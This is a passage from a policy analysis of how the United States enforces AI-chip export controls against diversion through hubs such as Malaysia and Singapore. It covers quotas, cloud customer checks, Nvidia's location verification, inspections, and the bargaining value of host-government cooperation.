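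Washington can write such a rule without asking any other government, but finding out who has broken it is much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rely on somebody being able to verify how buyers use the chips and detect diversion through third countries. The controls provide no way to do either. The Gigabyte rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai even though American rules presumably applied to it the whole way.

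In 1982 European governments defeated a similar US claim of authority by ordering their firms to deliver. No host country seems to have tried this with AI chips, and a data-centre operator would gain little from such an order, because its next shipment would still depend on BIS. Controls that continue to apply to a chip after export therefore work best on companies that want to buy again, and are much less effective against a shell company created for a single order.

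### Country quotas and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to avoid some of this investigative work by limiting how many chips most countries could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes in detail. The first tier, 18 close allies and chipmaking partners, could buy freely. The third, which included China, Russia and Iran, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were in the second tier, and each got a quota of 49,901 H100s through 2027.

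BIS set the quota in TPP, its measure of computing power, so newer, faster chips used it up sooner. A company from a second-tier country could apply for a much larger allowance if it met strict security standards and cut its supply-chain ties with China. CSIS converted both limits into numbers of Nvidia's newer chips.

| Limit through 2027 | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota | 49,901 | 21,988 | 13,193 |
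| Approved local company | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 |

American companies had different limits. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and three quarters in the first tier, with no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

A quota needs little help from the host state, because the exporter can count chips as it licenses them. It also leaves fewer spare chips to smuggle. The Allied rations of the First World War worked in a similar way, but they were based on what each neutral country had imported before the war. The Diffusion Rule instead gave India and Yemen the same quota, about 50,000 H100s. A country that needed only 5,000 chips could in principle have sent 45,000 to China without exceeding its quota, while a country with a large data-centre industry would have run out quickly. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 50,000 H100s use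 roughly 62 megawatts before cooling. CSIS cites a forecast that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027.

The rule also exempted small orders from the quota. A company could buy up to 1,699 H100s by notifying BIS, so thirty companies together could have imported more than their country's entire quota. BIS would have had to check whether the companies were really separate, but the host government keeps the company register.

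The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, partly because the rule would damage relations with the dozens of countries in the second tier. Quotas for AI chips therefore never had a real test. The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 also removed controls on model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned, according to Holland & Knight.

### Making sellers and data centres check their customers

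The November rule limits the computing power that Chinese customers can rent rather than the number of chips in a country, so enforcing it requires checking who the customers are. Ansari rates such checks as "near-term", meaning they need some engineering work but no new science. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. They can add up these hours and flag any customer who approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data.

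Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who are trying to hide their training. Customers can also stay under the November limit by dividing their business among providers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 without any data centre reaching the limit, though it would struggle to train one large model on them.

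The exporting state needs the host state less for these checks because private companies carry out most of them. Secondary sanctions made banks in Turkey and elsewhere do a similar job. The exporting state still needs the host's help when a customer lies about its owners, because a data centre can't force a shell company to reveal who controls it.

Washington may also be able to buy information from individuals. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their evidence, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An employee in Kuala Lumpur could tell BIS about a false invoice without going through Malaysian customs. However, a reward paid from fines is worth little if the smugglers have nothing the United States can seize.

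### Location checks

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is far fewer than the nearly 900,000 chips that the United States licensed for Chinese companies in six months.

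The software estimates a chip's location partly from how long it takes to answer a message, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × (milliseconds until the answer ÷ 2)

If a computer in Singapore gets the correct answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

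This works only if the answer comes from that chip. An operator might copy the chip's secret key to a machine in Malaysia and answer from there, so the key has to be very hard to extract. Smugglers can also disconnect the chip, in which case Nvidia would know that it had stopped answering but not where it was. Ansari argues that hardware checks should aim to make tampering visible, because making it impossible is unrealistic. By that standard, a chip that stops answering provides useful evidence if somebody follows it up.

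Congress is close to making some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require electronic tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the ways to comply. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

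The chip industry's trade association had called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's engineers privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its November announcement makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible. Neither the act nor the AI Overwatch Act was law by 4 December, but Eastland reports that congressional leaders had by then agreed to attach both to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.

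Location signals reduce the exporter's reliance on the host country more than any other method discussed here. Nvidia can detect that a chip has left Johor without Malaysian customs inspecting the shipment. But Nvidia has not said what it will do if a customer refuses to comply with its new location requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement also does not cover chips that smugglers already have, or some kinds of buyers.

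### Inspectors

When a chip stops responding, someone has to inspect it in person. BIS stations export control officers abroad to do this, but it has very few. In 2025, researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have added staff since then, but Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres, and the officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods.

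An inspector does not need to count every chip. If a share m of the chips on the inventory is missing and the inspector looks for n of them, chosen at random, then

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 2% of a data centre's 10,000 chips are missing, looking for 150 serial numbers gives about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is gone. If 10% are missing, looking for 29 gives about the same chance. A careful visit might therefore take only a day or two, and the harder problem is visiting enough sites often enough.

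Inspection visits also have to be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which an operator can prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an operator with a month's notice could borrow chips from another site or hide evidence of a forbidden customer.

American officials need the host government's active help to inspect at short notice, so a government that admits an inspector within 24 hours offers much more than one that takes six weeks to arrange a visit. Nvidia plans to continue its own inspections after delivery, which it can require by contract. This avoids the diplomatic problem, but it means Nvidia would be judging customers it wants to keep.

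### What a hub's help is worth

A hypothetical example illustrates how much an exporter might offer a hub's government for help against smuggling. Suppose the hub receives 100,000 chips a year, and smugglers divert 10% of them if the government does nothing but 2% if it helps. Its help then prevents 8,000 diversions a year. The exporter could instead prevent all 10,000 by stopping sales to the hub, but it would lose 90,000 lawful sales.

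Let b be the exporter's gain from a lawful sale and h the harm it suffers from a diverted chip. To keep the sums simple, assume that the 8,000 chips saved from diversion bring neither gain nor harm. The exporter's yearly results are

selling without help = 90,000b − 10,000h

selling with help = 90,000b − 2,000h

stopping sales = 0

The most it should pay for help is the difference between the second result and the better of the other two.

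| Harm from one diverted chip | Best choice without help | Most the help is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1b | Keep selling | 8,000b |
| 5b | Keep selling | 40,000b |
| 9b | Either | 72,000b |
| 20b | Stop sales | 50,000b |
| 45b | Stop sales | 0 |

An exporter that worries only a little about diversion has no reason to pay a hub much to help prevent it. The hub's help becomes more valuable as the exporter's concern grows, but only until the harm from a diverted sale reaches nine times the gain from a lawful one. Beyond that point, the exporter would rather stop selling than accept 10% diversion, so its threat to cut the hub off is credible, and the hub may help without payment to keep its own supply. A hub therefore gains most from an exporter that worries about smuggling but still badly wants the sales.

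The exporter can also reduce the hub's leverage by stopping only some of the sales. Suppose 60% of the lawful chips go to American companies that the exporter trusts, and all the diversion comes from other buyers. Cutting off those other buyers would lose only 36,000 lawful sales. The exporter would do this once the harm from a diverted chip exceeded 3.6b. The most it would pay for the hub's help would fall from 72,000b to 28,800b. The November rule's exemption for American companies probably reduces Malaysia's leverage in this way.

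A hub's help is worth less if smugglers can use another hub. If half of the 8,000 chips reach China through Thailand instead, the first hub's help has prevented only 4,000 diversions. The exporter would then do better to negotiate with both countries together, or to make the payment depend on how many chips are diverted across the region.

Besides cash, the exporter can offer the third state a promise of future chip sales. If the exporter wants to make the 90,000 lawful sales anyway, it gives up little except flexibility by promising them several years ahead. The promise may be very valuable to a country whose banks won't lend to a data centre until they know the chips will arrive.

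### Assured access in exchange for enforcement

The Diffusion Rule contained an early offer of this sort. The FPS Review, in what appears to be a copy of the official summary, describes agreements under which a government would align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. In return, the Biden administration offered to double that government's quota to about 100,000 advanced chips. The rule ended before it was clear whether governments would accept.

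The Emirati arrangement of July 2026 has fewer published terms. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's commitment to preventing diversion but does not specify what that commitment requires. By the Federal Register notice's estimate, the change will save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year. One application can cover thousands of chips, so the main benefit is certainty about whether the chips will arrive. Approved companies must still follow the rules on prohibited users and uses, as Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

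Singapore has less certainty, because BIS will judge its applications case by case. A&O Shearman note that even countries in the older groups D:1 and D:4, which already needed licences, can normally expect approval. Good enforcement may help Singapore, but BIS has not said how much would be enough or what Singapore would get in return.

A better agreement would state what both the host and the exporter promise. The host might promise to keep a register of imported chips, share customs records and admit inspectors within two days. The exporter might promise a minimum number of chips, or approval within a fixed time, for long enough for a data centre to recover its costs. The exporter would also need a way to respond if the host broke a promise. If it could at first hold back only new shipments and not interfere with installed chips, investors would face less risk of the kind of hold-up that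 led Russia to build pipelines around Ukraine, but the exporter would have to accept slower punishment.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the State Department's partnership on AI supply chains, looks like a natural place to make such bargains. When the Emirates joined in January 2026 they were its ninth member. By June The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21:

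- In the Americas: the United States, Argentina and Costa Rica.
- In Europe: the EU itself, Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden.
- In the Middle East and Asia: Israel, Qatar, the UAE, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
- In the Pacific: Australia.

The list leaves out Malaysia. It also leaves out Thailand, Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan, although most American computer imports come from those four. The National also reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI in June, but according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), the 35 signatories included industry representatives.

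Ten members went further on 15 November and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes ports, terminals and logistics networks as critical infrastructure and calls their protection "a shared endeavor". It also reaffirms cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. Five proposed working groups would cover subjects such as supply chains and security hubs.

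The declaration does not oblige a member to let goods through, adopt another member's export controls or inspect a shipment. It refers to "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. It contains no penalties and does not guarantee anyone a supply of chips. BIS released its rule requiring licences for Singapore the day after Singapore signed the declaration.

Pax Silica has one project that deals directly with the transit of goods. In June Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, which is not on The National's list of members. The scheme would approve shipments in advance, as Britain's navicerts did, verify the cargo and speed up processing. Because most AI chips travel by air, a similar scheme at Changi or Taoyuan airport would probably matter more.

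### Pressure or consent

Supporters of pressuring other governments argue that those governments seldom restrict profitable sales until refusing hurts them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations defends the MATCH Act, which sets a deadline for allies, by pointing to widespread Chinese efforts to exploit gaps between countries' rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others went further and asked the Commerce Department to suspend all licences for Nvidia's AI chips and servers bound for China and Southeast Asia, ZDNet Korea reports.

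Recent cases are good evidence that pressure can change what third states do. Former officials say the Dutch would not have restricted ASML when they did without American pressure. India's exports of listed electronics to Russia collapsed soon after a warning to its banks. Malaysia said it had no reason to investigate Megaspeed's local business, then began investigating within days.

Critics reply that such results can do harm later. CSIS warned in early 2025 that countries in the second tier would notice how easily Washington could use its controls against them. It expected some to work together on AI systems that were good enough for most purposes and less dependent on the United States. They might also prefer open models, which anyone can download and which China was releasing in large numbers. The Trump administration then repealed the Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200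 to China with a 25% tariff, while Congress tried to tighten the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this unpredictability gives allies a strong reason to diversify.

The critics have less evidence that countries will turn to Chinese chips. CSIS itself judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because its chips were one or two generations behind and it could not make enough of them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's AI processors, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. G42 gave up its Chinese partners to get American chips. Chatham House cites the growth of national AI projects as a sign of diversification, but many of these projects also buy from Nvidia.

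Supporters of pressure can fairly say that the predicted switch has not happened. Critics can answer that it would take years, and that a country does not have to abandon Nvidia to become less dependent on it. Pressure also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", although he supported extra safeguards and was ready to install Nvidia's software if it helped with approvals.

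On present evidence, pressure gets quick results from countries that need American chips, and it works better when those countries know what they must do to end it. Singapore faced the licence requirement despite its record of cooperation. Governments have less reason to cooperate if they would be treated the same for delaying, which should concern supporters of pressure as much as critics.

### Does leverage wear out?

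People often say that a state's leverage weakens once the state uses it. Suppose an alternative supplier would cost a buyer 100 to develop, last ten years and save the buyer 30 in any year when the usual supply was cut off. If the buyer puts the chance of a cut-off at 10% each year, it expects to save 10 × 0.1 × 30 = 30, so it does not develop the alternative. After a real cut-off, the buyer may raise its estimate to 50%. The expected saving is then 150, and the alternative is worth developing even if the supply has already returned.

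The supertankers built during the Suez closure and Russia's pipelines around Ukraine fit this account. So does Chinese toolmakers' growing share of their home market since the controls on ASML, although the Chinese government wanted its own toolmakers before the controls began. A buyer can also reduce its dependence on a product without finding another supplier. Chinese developers have responded to scarce chips by writing more efficient software, according to Chatham House, which gives DeepSeek as an example.

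Denmark used its position in the Sound as leverage for more than four centuries. The United States has threatened foreign banks many times, and they still fear losing access to the dollar. Leverage seems to last when people find each use of it easier to bear than the alternative. A state can also lose leverage it never uses, because rivals develop new products anyway.

A hub can also lose its leverage by withholding help. Nvidia's location software and the monthly reports to BIS are both ways to get information without relying on Malaysian customs. Once these systems work, Malaysia will find it hard to bargain with the same information.

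The exporter also faces a deadline. Ansari estimates from earlier studies that chips that can securely measure their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so a government could add such a feature by regulating them. If strict controls encourage rival manufacturers during those years, regulating these few companies may no longer be enough by the time the technology is ready.

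### The exporter's own exposure

A government that presses third states should know what they could withhold in return. Mexico sold the United States $89.9 billion of computer equipment in 2025. If those deliveries stopped, the next three suppliers, Taiwan, Vietnam and Thailand, would have to increase their combined sales of $140.1 billion by 64% to replace them. With 10% spare capacity, they could cover only about a sixth of the loss.

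Having more than one assembly country therefore helps only if the others can expand. Server makers have little reason to keep expensive production lines idle for a rare emergency, so a government that wants this capacity may have to pay for it. It can also make cheaper preparations, such as approving designs and parts from a second factory, which carmakers had not finished doing before the Nexperia dispute.

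A spare route depends mostly on airports, landing rights and freighters. An exporter could arrange for an airline to use a second airport if the first one closed, and test the arrangement with ordinary cargo. Freighters out of Asia are almost full, so planes and handling crews might be harder to find than a second airport.

Finished chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because they quickly become outdated. CSIS cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip that has spent a year in a warehouse performs about 31% worse than a new one. Helium and gallium are better suited because they do not become obsolete and make up a small part of a chip's cost. If helium accounts for half a per cent of that cost, as in the earlier illustration, a six-month supply would cost about a quarter of a per cent of the cost of a year's chip production, plus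 storage. Governments could hold such stocks jointly with Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the fabs are. The San Francisco Declaration calls for diversified supply chains but does not commit its members to hold any stocks.
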